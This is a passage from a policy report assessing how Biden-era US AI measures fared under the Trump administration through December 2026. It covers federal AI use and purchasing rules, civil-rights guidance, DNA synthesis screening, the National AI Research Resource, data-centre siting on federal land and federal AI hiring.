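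The exemption may be growing. In August 2026, the government's personnel office advised agencies that AI used to help evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact class, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026). But M-25-21 lists federal hiring as a sensitive use.

### Purchasing rules

The two purchasing memoranda also have much in common. Both tell agencies to avoid depending on one supplier, to secure rights to their own data, and to test products with data the supplier has not seen. M-24-18 recommended contracts that stop suppliers from using agency data to train commercial AI without permission. M-25-22 requires every agency's process for AI contracts to include this restriction. It also sets a policy of buying American AI where the law allows.

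Biden's OMB had told agencies to make suppliers identify possible biases and, where appropriate, hand over the results of tests for discrimination. It also set detailed terms for facial recognition, including accuracy across different groups. M-25-22 has only a general instruction to consider and reduce risks to civil rights, civil liberties and privacy. An agency may still ask for the test results, but a supplier is less likely to produce them if its contract doesn't require them.

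### The inventories and the April 2026 deadline

Each year civilian agencies publish a list of the ways they use AI. The totals have grown quickly:

| Inventory | Uses reported | Flagged as risky |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 710 | Not required |
| 2024, first count | 1,757 | 227 |
| 2024, later count | About 2,133 | 351 |
| 2025 | 3,611 | 445 |

Reports of growth differ because there are two counts for 2024. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a 105% increase from the first count. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* (2026) gives the later count, which implies a 69% increase. Some of the growth comes from better reporting. NASA's total rose from 18 uses to 425, mainly because it began to include research projects. Nearly half of the 445 high-impact uses (215) are at the Department of Veterans Affairs.

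The inventories also suggest that Biden's safeguards had barely come into force when he left office. Agencies were supposed to apply them by 1 December 2024 or switch the systems off. *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024), from the council of agencies' chief information officers (CIO Council), shows that 206 of the 227 uses flagged in the first count received extensions of up to a year. Agencies had done much of the work, though. The council's *AI in Action* reports impact assessments for more than 80% of the flagged uses and independent evaluations for more than 70%.

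Vought's memorandum set a new deadline of 3 April 2026, 16 months after Biden's. Shortly before the new deadline, more than 85% of the high-impact systems in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards in the 2025 inventory, according to Brookings. The public therefore could not check these systems, but the gaps do not show that the systems were unsafe, because an agency may have tested a system without recording the test.

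FedScoop reported that several agencies added details to their inventories around the deadline, and that some removed the high-impact label from systems. There is no known public count of how many systems met the requirements or how many systems agencies switched off. Friedler noted that Veterans Affairs had published less about its safeguards in 2025 than in 2024.

Later reports suggest that some agencies were still struggling. In September 2026, the Small Business Administration's inspector general said the agency needed an AI governance board and better classification of high-impact uses (FedScoop, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*, 2026). M-25-21 had required large agencies to convene such boards by July 2025. In October, an Agriculture Department IT official called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable'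 due to cuts*, 2026). Human oversight is one of the safeguards for high-impact systems.

### What Congress requires

Some of these duties are set by statute, so no president can end them alone. The AI in Government Act, which Trump signed in December 2020, requires OMB to guide agencies on AI and requires agencies to publish compliance plans every two years until 2036. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 requires the inventories and tells OMB to make sure that AI contracts follow its guidance. Under Trump, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) let agencies report ordinary commercial products more briefly, but said the law did not allow them to leave those uses out.

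Trump first ordered the inventories in Executive Order 13960 in December 2020, and Congress wrote them into law two years later. Their survival therefore shows little about whether Trump's officials valued Biden's policies.

The chief AI officers and the detailed safeguards are better evidence. Biden created the government-wide officer posts in EO 14110, and OMB set the safeguards by memorandum. Vought could have abolished the posts and written much weaker guidance, but he kept the posts and most of the safeguards.

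| Administrative measure | July 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public inventories and compliance plans | Kept | Kept |
| Chief AI officers and governance boards | Recast | Recast |
| Impact assessments, testing, monitoring and waivers | Recast | Recast |
| Purchasing rules on competition and data | Recast | Recast |
| Group comparisons, notice of AI-based denials and opt-outs | Dropped | Dropped |

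These are grades on paper. The missing information on high-impact systems makes practice much harder to grade.

### Guidance for employers, landlords and lenders

The parts of EO 14110 on civil rights, consumers and workers also covered AI systems outside the government. Biden told the Labor Department to publish best practices for employers and to advise federal contractors that use AI in hiring on how to avoid discrimination. He told the housing department to explain how fair-housing law applies to software that screens tenants or targets housing advertisements. He encouraged the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), an independent agency, to use its own powers.

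These documents mostly explained existing laws. For example, in 2023, before Biden's order, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the laws against job discrimination, published guidance on checking hiring software for "disparate impact", which occurs when a rule that looks neutral excludes one group much more than another. As a rule of thumb, the EEOC considers that a group's pass rate deserves scrutiny if it is below four fifths of the highest group's. If software passes 60 of 100 male applicants but 30 of 100 female ones, the women's rate is only half the men's. The employer may then have to show that the software tests for something the job requires.

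Trump's officials withdrew or disowned this guidance in stages:

| Guidance | What happened | July 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEOC advice on hiring software, 2022 and 2023 | The EEOC took it off its website in January 2025 | Dropped | Dropped |
| Labor Department advice for federal contractors, 2024 | Trump revoked the 1965 order behind it on 21 January 2025 | Dropped | Dropped |
| Labor Department best practices for employers, 2024 | The department warned in January 2025 that they might not reflect current policy | Dropped in practice | Dropped in practice |
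| CFPB circulars on explaining credit denials by algorithm, 2022 and 2023 | The CFPB withdrew them on 12 May 2025 | Dropped | Dropped |
| Housing department advice on tenant screening and advertisements, 2024 | The department withdrew it in September 2025 | Kept | Dropped |

The CFPB said it was withdrawing dozens of guidance documents partly to reduce the burden on companies. The disagreement over discrimination is more fundamental. In April 2025, Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. He argued that employers who fear liability for unequal results will start considering race and sex, which is itself unfair and often illegal.

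Supporters of the rules reply that software can discriminate without anyone intending it. A program that is not given an applicant's race may still rely on a postcode that closely correlates with race. A ban on deliberate discrimination would probably miss this, which is why M-24-10 directed agencies to look for such stand-ins. Trump's objection is strongest against employers who adjust results to meet a quota and weaker against testing software for errors, since an employer can fix a faulty program without favouring anyone.

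The underlying laws remain. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so a rejected applicant can still sue. Lenders must still give reasons when they refuse credit. But federal agencies now give people less help in working out how those laws apply to AI.

One part of Biden's programme for workers continued. EO 14110 ordered studies of AI's effects on jobs and of help for workers who lose them. Trump's Action Plan also recommended research on the labour market and retraining for displaced workers. This part of the programme counts as recast at both dates.

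### Two meanings of bias

The same dispute led the Action Plan to recommend that NIST cut diversity, misinformation and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. The voluntary framework, published in January 2023, advises organizations to prioritize workforce diversity and inclusion when they manage AI risks, and to assess their models' environmental effects. A 2024 supplement on generative AI covers misinformation. Trump's advisers thought government guidance should not push developers to restrict speech or adopt political goals.

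The recommendation set no deadline and did not propose abolishing the framework. It also did not mention "harmful bias", which the framework treats as a separate problem. NIST could therefore follow the recommendation and still advise companies to check whether their systems make more errors for some groups.

On the day the plan came out, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It sets two principles for large language models that agencies buy. The models should be truthful, which includes indicating uncertainty, and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Trump cited a model that had changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and the Founding Fathers, when asked for pictures of them.

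Suppliers can demonstrate compliance by disclosing material such as the standing instructions they give a model, without handing over its weights. In memorandum M-26-04, issued in December 2025, OMB explained how to write the principles into contracts and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures.

Brookings accepts that political bias in language models is a real problem and that neutrality is a reasonable aim, but considers a truly neutral system difficult or impossible to build. It wants the government to apply the order evenly. It doubts that the Pentagon's work with xAI fits the order's spirit, because xAI has altered its model to reflect the political preferences of its founder, Elon Musk.

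Both administrations used federal contracts to control bias in AI. Biden's officials wanted to know whether a system treated some groups worse than others, while Trump's neutrality order concerns the political slant of a model's answers. A supplier's chatbot could comply with the order while its benefits program wrongly rejected older people's claims more often. The order therefore counts as a new measure, and Biden's requirement that suppliers report on discrimination counts as dropped at both dates.

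## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

The federal government can use its funding to influence the makers of synthetic DNA, as it does with AI suppliers. Under EO 14110, Biden's officials told federally funded laboratories to buy DNA only from companies that check orders for dangerous sequences. Trump asked for a tougher version of the rule in May 2025, but his officials took eighteen months to write it. Meanwhile, experts disagreed about whether the old rule still applied.

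### The risk and the checks

Biologists can order DNA online. They send a company a sequence written in the four chemical letters (nucleotides) of the genetic code, and the company makes the molecule and ships it. Researchers use this DNA to develop vaccines and drugs, among other things. *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), describes the danger that people without a peaceful purpose could obtain sequences that would be harmful if misused. In the worst case, a customer could order parts of a dangerous pathogen.

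AI could add to the danger by helping people without expertise use the synthetic DNA they buy, which is one reason CAISI tests models for biological risks. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) note in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that researchers still see DNA synthesis as the key point for stopping misuse, because it is where a digital design becomes physical material.

The concern is older than today's AI. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists in New York made infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA without starting from a live virus. In 2006, a reporter for *The Guardian* bought a fragment of smallpox virus DNA from a commercial supplier. The fragment contained 78 of the genome's approximately 185,000 letters, and scientists had advised the reporter on how to keep the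 hazard low. Some biosecurity experts replied that buying short pieces of DNA is only the first step in a complicated process, and that a pathogen can be obtained in many other ways.

To screen an order, a supplier checks who the customer is and compares the requested DNA with "sequences of concern", which are linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. According to *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*, recent American, British and international standards agree that suppliers should verify every customer's identity. If an order contains a sequence of concern, they should also verify that the customer is legitimate and has a legitimate use for it. A vaccine researcher may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus, so suppliers should respond to a match with questions rather than an automatic refusal.

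### The 2024 framework

Companies began screening orders voluntarily in the 2000s, and in 2009 five of them formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which has a common screening protocol. The health department published voluntary guidance in 2010 and updated it in 2023. Because screening was voluntary, a company could save money by skipping it. Epstein and colleagues explain that human experts had to examine suspicious matches while the price of DNA was falling, which left companies less money to pay for the work.

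In section 4.4 of EO 14110, Biden used research grants to encourage screening. He told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to write a screening framework, and told agencies that fund life-science research to make compliance a condition of their grants. OSTP published the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* on 29 April 2024 and presented it as a way to manage the risks of AI while gaining its benefits in biology.

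The framework bound federally funded buyers and exempted privately funded ones. Suppliers had to comply only if they wanted to sell to federally funded buyers. The framework covered DNA, RNA and benchtop machines that make them in the buyer's own laboratory. It also applied to research abroad that American agencies paid for, according to a customer guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites estimates that about three quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA are federally funded, so most suppliers had a strong reason to comply.

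To qualify, a supplier had to attest that it followed the framework. It could post the statement on a public website or give it to both the customer and the funding agency (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, *Providers*, 2025). Molecular Assemblies, for example, "self-attests" in its *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework* that it complies, and promises to update the statement if anything changes.

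Biden wanted something firmer than self-attestation to be in place eventually. A published *Correction* to Epstein and colleagues' article describes how NIST gathered views on how to verify that suppliers complied, while the Department of Homeland Security had to develop stress tests for screening systems.

Sources differ on when the buyers' duty began. Northwestern University's *Federal Framework for Screening the Synthesis of Nucleic Acids* gives 26 October 2024. Guides written after OSTP revised the framework in September 2024, including Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*, give 26 April 2025. Agencies had started to prepare by November 2024, when the Department of Energy told grant officers, in *Implementation of the Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, how to apply the framework to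 the department's awards.

A second stage was due on 13 October 2026. From then on, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, suppliers were to try to screen for more kinds of harmful sequence, and manufacturers were to build screening into benchtop machines.

### Trump's order of May 2025

Trump revoked EO 14110 in January 2025 but left the framework alone for more than three months. On 5 May, nine days after the later start date, he signed EO 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). Most of it concerns "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful or more contagious. Trump accused the Biden administration of overseeing this research too loosely, but did not mention AI.

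In section 4(b) of his order, Trump gave OSTP 90 days to "revise or replace" the framework. He asked for "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening, repeating three adjectives Biden's OSTP had used a year earlier, but he wanted stronger enforcement. Under section 7, every federal life-science grant or contract must state that compliance with the order is material to the government's decision to pay. This wording refers to the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, so a laboratory that took the money while knowingly breaking the rules could face a fraud case. A violator could also immediately lose its current funding and be barred from new grants for up to five years.

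Trump went beyond Biden's framework on private buyers too. Section 5 gave officials 180 days to develop a strategy that included screening in laboratories without federal funding, and to draft a proposal for Congress if they lacked the legal power to carry it out.

The Action Plan took the same position in July 2025. It recommended that the government require institutions with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen properly, and enforce this requirement instead of relying on voluntary attestation. It also recommended a way for suppliers to share data on suspicious customers, since a customer rejected by one company can try another. These recommendations restored the connection to AI that was missing from EO 14292, because they were part of an AI plan.

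### Fifteen months without a replacement

OSTP missed its deadline of 3 August 2025, and the replacement appeared on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organization, puts the delay at 15 months in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

It is unclear what rule applied in the meantime. Epstein and colleagues at RAND, a research organization, wrote in June 2026 that EO 14292 had "countermanded" the funding requirements and left the future of screening uncertain. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, by contrast, treats the 2024 framework as current until OSTP revised it. Mehta and Hopkins date the uncertainty to January 2025, when Trump revoked the order on which the framework was based.

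The text of EO 14292 supports part of each reading. Trump did not suspend or withdraw the 2024 framework, so it formally remained in place. But he told funding agencies to make sure that laboratories used suppliers that followed "the updated Framework", which did not exist yet. An agency that wanted to enforce the rule had only the 2024 framework, which was about to be replaced, and could not yet check suppliers against the new one.

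Official guidance left the status of the 2024 requirements unclear. As late as September 2026, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the health department's ASPR, still described them under a notice that agencies would revise or replace them. Some suppliers continued as before. Eurofins Genomics' *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance*, for example, encouraged customers to read the 2024 framework and warned them about its stricter second stage.

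A related policy on risky experiments was also replaced late, leaving a similar gap. Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that Biden's version was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, one day after Trump ordered a replacement within 120 days. According to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), OSTP approved the new policy on 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. Mehta and Hopkins report that cuts to staff and budgets had stalled important biosecurity work at the health department, although OSTP was responsible for the DNA screening framework.

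### How well voluntary screening works

During the gap, protection depended largely on suppliers choosing to screen orders. Mehta and Hopkins found that by 2024 the major companies commonly did so, but smaller ones were inconsistent. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* also calls screening "uneven across industry". Neither source gives the percentage of suppliers that screened or of orders that were screened.

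The evidence on the software is better. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) tested four screening programs that their developers had recently strengthened against AI-designed sequences. Two reliably detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides without further changes, which exceeded the 2024 framework's standard. The other two improved after upgrades. Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, concluded that the tools were effective but that developers also urgently needed other approaches, because AI keeps changing the threat.

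These results are encouraging for good software that its developers keep up to date. They give little evidence of how many suppliers use such software, or what staff do when it flags an order. The *Guardian* purchase did test a supplier's whole process, but it was a single order placed twenty years ago. Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds work on DNA security, has set targets for 2030 that cover both questions. It wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

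### The policy of November 2026

The replacement is the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6). It keeps Biden's basic method of using research funding to steer buyers towards suppliers that screen, but a supplier's own assurance that it screens is no longer enough.

| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Buyers with federal life-science funding | The same |
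| Proof that a supplier screens | The supplier's own statement | Screening systems that NIST has verified, and a public list of approved suppliers |
| Benchtop machines | Covered, with built-in screening planned for October 2026 | The machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use |
| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Screeners also report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI |
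| Penalties | Compliance is a condition of funding | Also possible fraud liability, immediate loss of funding and up to five years without grants |
| Full effect | Second stage due in October 2026 | October 2027 |

Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also test suppliers and their screening systems for weaknesses. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from a company that trains research staff, says that the health and agriculture departments will together maintain the list of approved suppliers.

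*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*, gives the views of three American experts. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary screening to verification real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work in so little time. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy would make misuse harder, but regretted that it covers only federally funded researchers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange the many machines already in laboratories, but does not require them to.

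The new penalties could also fall hardest on institutions with few compliance staff. *Why implementation gaps could undermine synthetic nucleic acid oversight* (2025) warned that the government risked overburdening such institutions. Under the 2026 policy, one researcher's violation can count against a whole university, and Esvelt expects biosafety officers to have much more work.

Monrad and colleagues, who have long championed screening, welcomed the policy as "a big step". They also accepted that technical advances could one day make screening less reliable than they had hoped, and said they would then be ready to give it a lower priority. Two administrations' support shows that screening can survive a change in politics, but its value also depends on how biology and AI develop.

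### Bills in Congress

NSTM-6 does not bind private buyers or the companies that supply only them. NTI notes that the policy "encourages" screening of all orders but provides no means of enforcing it outside federally funded research. A later president could also revise the policy. In July 2025, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had asked Congress, in *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework*, to write the funding requirements into law so that successive administrations would not keep reversing them.

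Two bipartisan bills would create a wider duty to screen orders. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741 in January 2026. Mehta and Hopkins describe it as the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector. The House bill, H.R. 10197, dates from 31 August 2026 and went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Neither bill had passed by early December, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. NTI wants the next Congress to combine them into a single law and pass it early in its term.

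Many of the companies that would have to comply with a screening law support one. GEN's *Open Letter* (June 2026) calls for mandatory screening and record-keeping. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists American DNA manufacturers among the signatories, along with Nobel laureates and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, companies that already screen have a commercial reason to support a mandate, because competitors that do not screen would lose access to the world's largest market.

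Mehta and Hopkins see the same incentive as a possible problem, since large companies can afford compliance more easily and might use regulation to keep out smaller rivals. They also think an American law would have effects abroad, because American buyers make roughly 30–40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA and foreign suppliers would have to screen orders to keep selling to them.

### The grades

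| Date | On paper | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Kept, pending a replacement | Interrupted: the 2024 rule was in doubt and its replacement unwritten |
| December 2026 | Recast, with verification and stronger penalties | Not yet working: the new duties take full effect in October 2027 |

The July 2025 grade depends on how one reads EO 14292. If Epstein and colleagues are right that it cancelled the funding requirements, the buyers' duty was dropped in 2025 and returned in 2026. A grade of "kept" fits the order's text better, because Trump told OSTP to revise or replace the framework and did not withdraw it. OSTP was also responsible for writing the rules throughout.

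The measure grew stronger on paper at every step after May 2025, but federally funded laboratories will have waited almost two and a half years, from April 2025 to October 2027, for a purchasing rule that is fully in force and whose status nobody disputes. The wait continued even after NSTM-6 came out, because it replaced the 2024 framework before its own purchasing deadlines arrived.

The screening policy's survival on paper was clearly deliberate, since Trump ordered a stronger version. His reason differed from Biden's, which suggests that the case for screening does not depend on one view of AI. But industry support made the choice easier, and the long delay in writing the new rules suggests that they were not a high priority.

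## Public computing, data-centre sites and AI staff

Biden's directives also committed the government to expanding the country's AI capacity. Agencies were to give researchers computing time, lease federal land for data centres, recruit AI specialists and make it easier for foreign specialists to immigrate. Trump also wanted to build quickly and stay ahead of China, so these measures had a better chance of surviving than most. The computing and land programmes grew under him, though the land programme lost its environmental and labour conditions. Government hiring fell sharply in 2025 before officials started a new recruitment programme, and the policy of attracting skilled immigrants ended.

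### The National AI Research Resource

Few universities can afford the computing power needed to train large AI models or study them closely. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pools computers, data, models and software from federal agencies and companies, and researchers apply to use them. A team that needs several hundred chips for a month, for example, might get time on a government supercomputer or a company's cloud service instead of buying the chips.

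The idea became federal policy through the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which created a task force to plan the resource. In January 2023 the task force recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years. Congress did not provide money on that scale. But in EO 14110, Biden told the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, to start a pilot within 90 days. The pilot began in January 2024, with Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among the partners.

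In section 3.1 of the White House text of NSM-25, Biden told NSF to keep distributing computing power and data to universities, non-profits and independent researchers (including "trusted international collaborators") who would otherwise lack them.

The pilot was set to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (2026), so the Trump administration could have ended the programme by doing nothing. Instead, Trump's advisers recommended in the Action Plan that NSF work with more companies and lay the foundations for a "lean and sustainable" permanent operation. Six weeks later, NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) invited bids to run an operating centre.

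NSF announced the winners on 1 September 2026. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads the operating centre, working with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. According to NSF's *NSF establishes operations center for the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, they will run a single national portal, train and support users, coordinate the organizations that supply computing, and move the useful parts of the pilot into a permanent system.

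The number of users roughly doubled in a year. CPS-VO's *NSF Announces Funding to Establish the National AI Research Resource Operations Center* reports more than 400 research teams at the time of the call for bids. By September 2026 NSF reported over 800 research projects, and Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*, counted about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states. The three figures cover slightly different things, but all indicate growth after Trump took office.

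The budget is much smaller than the task force proposed in 2023. Bruch reports an award of $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year, compared with about $430 million a year in the proposal. The two sums do not cover the same things, because the award pays for running the centre while agencies and companies contribute most of the computing. But a resource that relies on contributions can shrink if a large partner keeps its chips for paying customers.

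Some researchers who might use NAIRR have also lost their grants, and a team that can no longer pay its staff has little use for computing time. From April 2025, NSF cancelled some grants that the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, considered too focused on diversity, equity and inclusion. Government Executive found that the cancelled projects included work on detecting deepfakes and on advancing AI.

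NAIRR now operates alongside a larger scientific project, the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. For the mission, the Energy Department is to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one platform and use AI to speed up research on national priorities. NAIRR belongs to NSF and serves researchers and teachers across the country, who mostly choose their own questions.

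The two programmes could support each other. Ashley Atkins, deputy director of the San Diego centre, told Bruch that the new operating centre was "specifically aligned" with Genesis because it would give the wider research community access to computing, data and training. Atkins has an incentive to link the centre to a presidential priority, and NSF did not mention Genesis in its own announcement. There is no sign that Genesis has absorbed NAIRR or taken over its users.

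NAIRR counts as kept at both dates because it has the same name, agency and purpose as under Biden. It did not depend on NSM-25, so the memorandum's end in June 2026 had no visible effect on it. It is also one of the few Biden-era measures that were stronger in practice by the end of 2026 than when Biden left office.

### Federal land for data centres

Six days before leaving office, Biden signed Executive Order 14141 (EO 14141), *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), to open federal land to AI developers. It told the Defense and Energy Departments to each find at least three suitable sites by 28 February 2025, if possible, and choose developers by 30 June. The developers' targets were to start building by January 2026 and have the data centres fully running by the end of 2027.

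On 23 January 2025, Trump told reporters, "I'd like to see federal lands opened up for data centers" (Shivaram, 2025, *Trump has tossed a lot of Biden policies*). He left EO 14141 in force for six months, and his officials began carrying it out. In April 2025 the Energy Department listed 16 possible sites and aimed to have data centres operating by the end of 2027, which was also Biden's target.

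On 23 July 2025, the day the Action Plan came out, Trump revoked EO 14141 and replaced it with Executive Order 14318 (EO 14318), printed in the Federal Register's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). He kept the offer of federal land but dropped most of what Biden had asked of developers in return:

| Subject | EO 14141 (Biden) | EO 14318 (Trump) |
|---|---|---|
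| Federal sites | Defense and Energy lease land for data centres; Interior finds land for clean power | Energy, Interior and Defense offer land |
| Permits | Agencies to aim for full approval by the end of 2025 | Faster environmental reviews, on private as well as federal land |
| Electricity | Developers obtain enough new clean power to match their use hour by hour | No clean-power condition; gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment eligible for support |
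| Labour | Wages, apprenticeships and union agreements count in choosing developers | No condition |
| Costs | Developers pay for power, grid connections and environmental reviews | No general rule; officials to offer loans, grants or tax incentives |
| AI models at the site | Operators sign a testing agreement with AISI | No condition |
| Spare computing | Operators plan to offer it to small firms on fair terms | No condition |

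The electricity condition in EO 14141 was the most demanding. A one-gigawatt data centre that runs all day uses 24 gigawatt-hours. A solar farm could generate that much during the day, but the developer would still have needed clean power at night, for example from batteries, a nuclear plant or a geothermal well. Gas plants counted as clean only if they captured at least 90% of their carbon dioxide and stored it permanently.

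Biden argued that without this condition, data centres would take clean power from other users or increase the grid's emissions. The argument against it was that it could delay developers, since one that could build a gas plant might have had to wait for a reactor or buy far more batteries. The labour standards were less strict. Officials had to consider them when comparing bids but could still choose a developer that scored poorly.

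Trump sped up permits mostly by exempting projects from individual study. He told agencies to identify types of construction that normally do little environmental harm and can skip a full review. A federal loan or grant for less than half of a project's cost no longer triggers a full review by itself. Officials can assess the effects of ten years of common construction work on endangered species all at once. A project can qualify if it adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand, involves at least $500 million of investment, or is designated by a department.

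Biden had also called for faster permits in EO 14141 and NSM-25, but in NSM-25 he asked for them to be consistent with the country's climate goals. Both administrations thought federal procedures were slowing construction, but they disagreed about what developers should have to do in exchange for help.

#### The sites so far

The day after Trump signed the order, the Energy Department chose four of its sites for development (*DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development*, 2025). Two had developers a year later. The department's largest project is at another site, in Portsmouth, Ohio.

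| Site | Developer | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio (Energy) | SB Energy, owned by SoftBank | Partnership announced in March 2026; first capacity due in 2028 |
| Paducah, Kentucky (Energy) | Brookfield, with NextEra for power | Selected in July 2026; completion due in 2031 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina (Energy) | Amentum | Selected in July 2026 to negotiate a lease |
| Idaho National Laboratory (Energy) | None known | Proposals requested in September 2025 |
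| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (Energy) | None | Proposals turned down for now, August 2026 |
| Fort Bliss, Texas (Army) | Carlyle | Conditionally selected in March 2026; first operations due in fiscal year 2027 |
| Dugway Proving Ground, Utah (Army) | CyrusOne | Conditionally selected in March 2026; first operations due in fiscal year 2029 |

Agencies select a developer before they sign a lease. The U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026) describes both of its selections as the start of exclusive negotiations. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center and Energy Project* (2026) says its selection is not a final award. In late August 2026, the Energy Department was still working to complete and sign leases at Portsmouth and Paducah, a spokesman told Pounds in *DOE dialing back data-center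 investment in Oak Ridge*. He gave no reason for setting Oak Ridge aside beyond the department's focus on the other two sites, and said large data centres were still possible at Oak Ridge later.

More sites may follow. In October 2025 the Air Force offered land at five bases for up to 50 years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Bases to Host AI Data Centers on Unused Land*.

Portsmouth is by far the biggest project. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed in August 2026 to lease the data centre for ten years. SB Energy, rather than the government, will be the landlord, and part of the site is private land. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) describes plans for 10 gigawatts of new generation, of which 9.2 would come from gas. ABC News'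 *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that one gigawatt can supply about 750,000 homes, so the planned generation could supply about 7.5 million.

The other two Energy Department projects also start with gas. *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) lists two gigawatts of gas generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of batteries at Paducah. Amentum plans to use gas at Savannah River until nuclear power is available. None of the three announcements mentions carbon capture. As planned, all three projects would have fallen short of Biden's electricity condition, at least at first, so dropping it changed what developers are building.

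One of Biden's conditions was that developers pay for new power plants and grid connections so that other customers' bills would not rise. Trump left this out of EO 14318, but his later "Ratepayer Protection Pledge" has the same aim, and the Energy Department says all three of its projects are consistent with the pledge. At Portsmouth, SB Energy is investing $4.2 billion with the local utility in transmission lines. Voters' anger about electricity bills gives politicians of both parties a reason to support making developers pay these costs, whatever they think about climate change.

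The land programme is running well behind Biden's timetable. The Energy Department announced its first developer almost nine months after his June 2025 deadline, and none of the programme's data centres is likely to be fully running by the end of 2027. But his dates were extremely ambitious, and projects of this size might have missed them under any president.

### AI staff in government

Agencies need people who understand AI to test models, write contracts and check whether software works. More of EO 14110's requirements dealt with hiring these people than with any other topic. Biden created a task force to coordinate the hiring, and the government's personnel office let agencies use a faster process to recruit for AI jobs. In October 2024 the White House said agencies had hired more than 250 AI specialists.

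Many of these recruits were vulnerable when Trump took office because new federal employees usually spend a year or more on probation, when they are easier to dismiss. In February 2025, agencies across the government dismissed thousands of probationary employees. The administration also cut the specialist teams that brought technologists into agencies. It made the U.S. Digital Service the official home of the Department of Government Efficiency and dismissed about 40 of its existing staff. Another 21 resigned in protest later in February. In March, the General Services Administration closed 18F, a team of several dozen programmers and designers who built software for other agencies.

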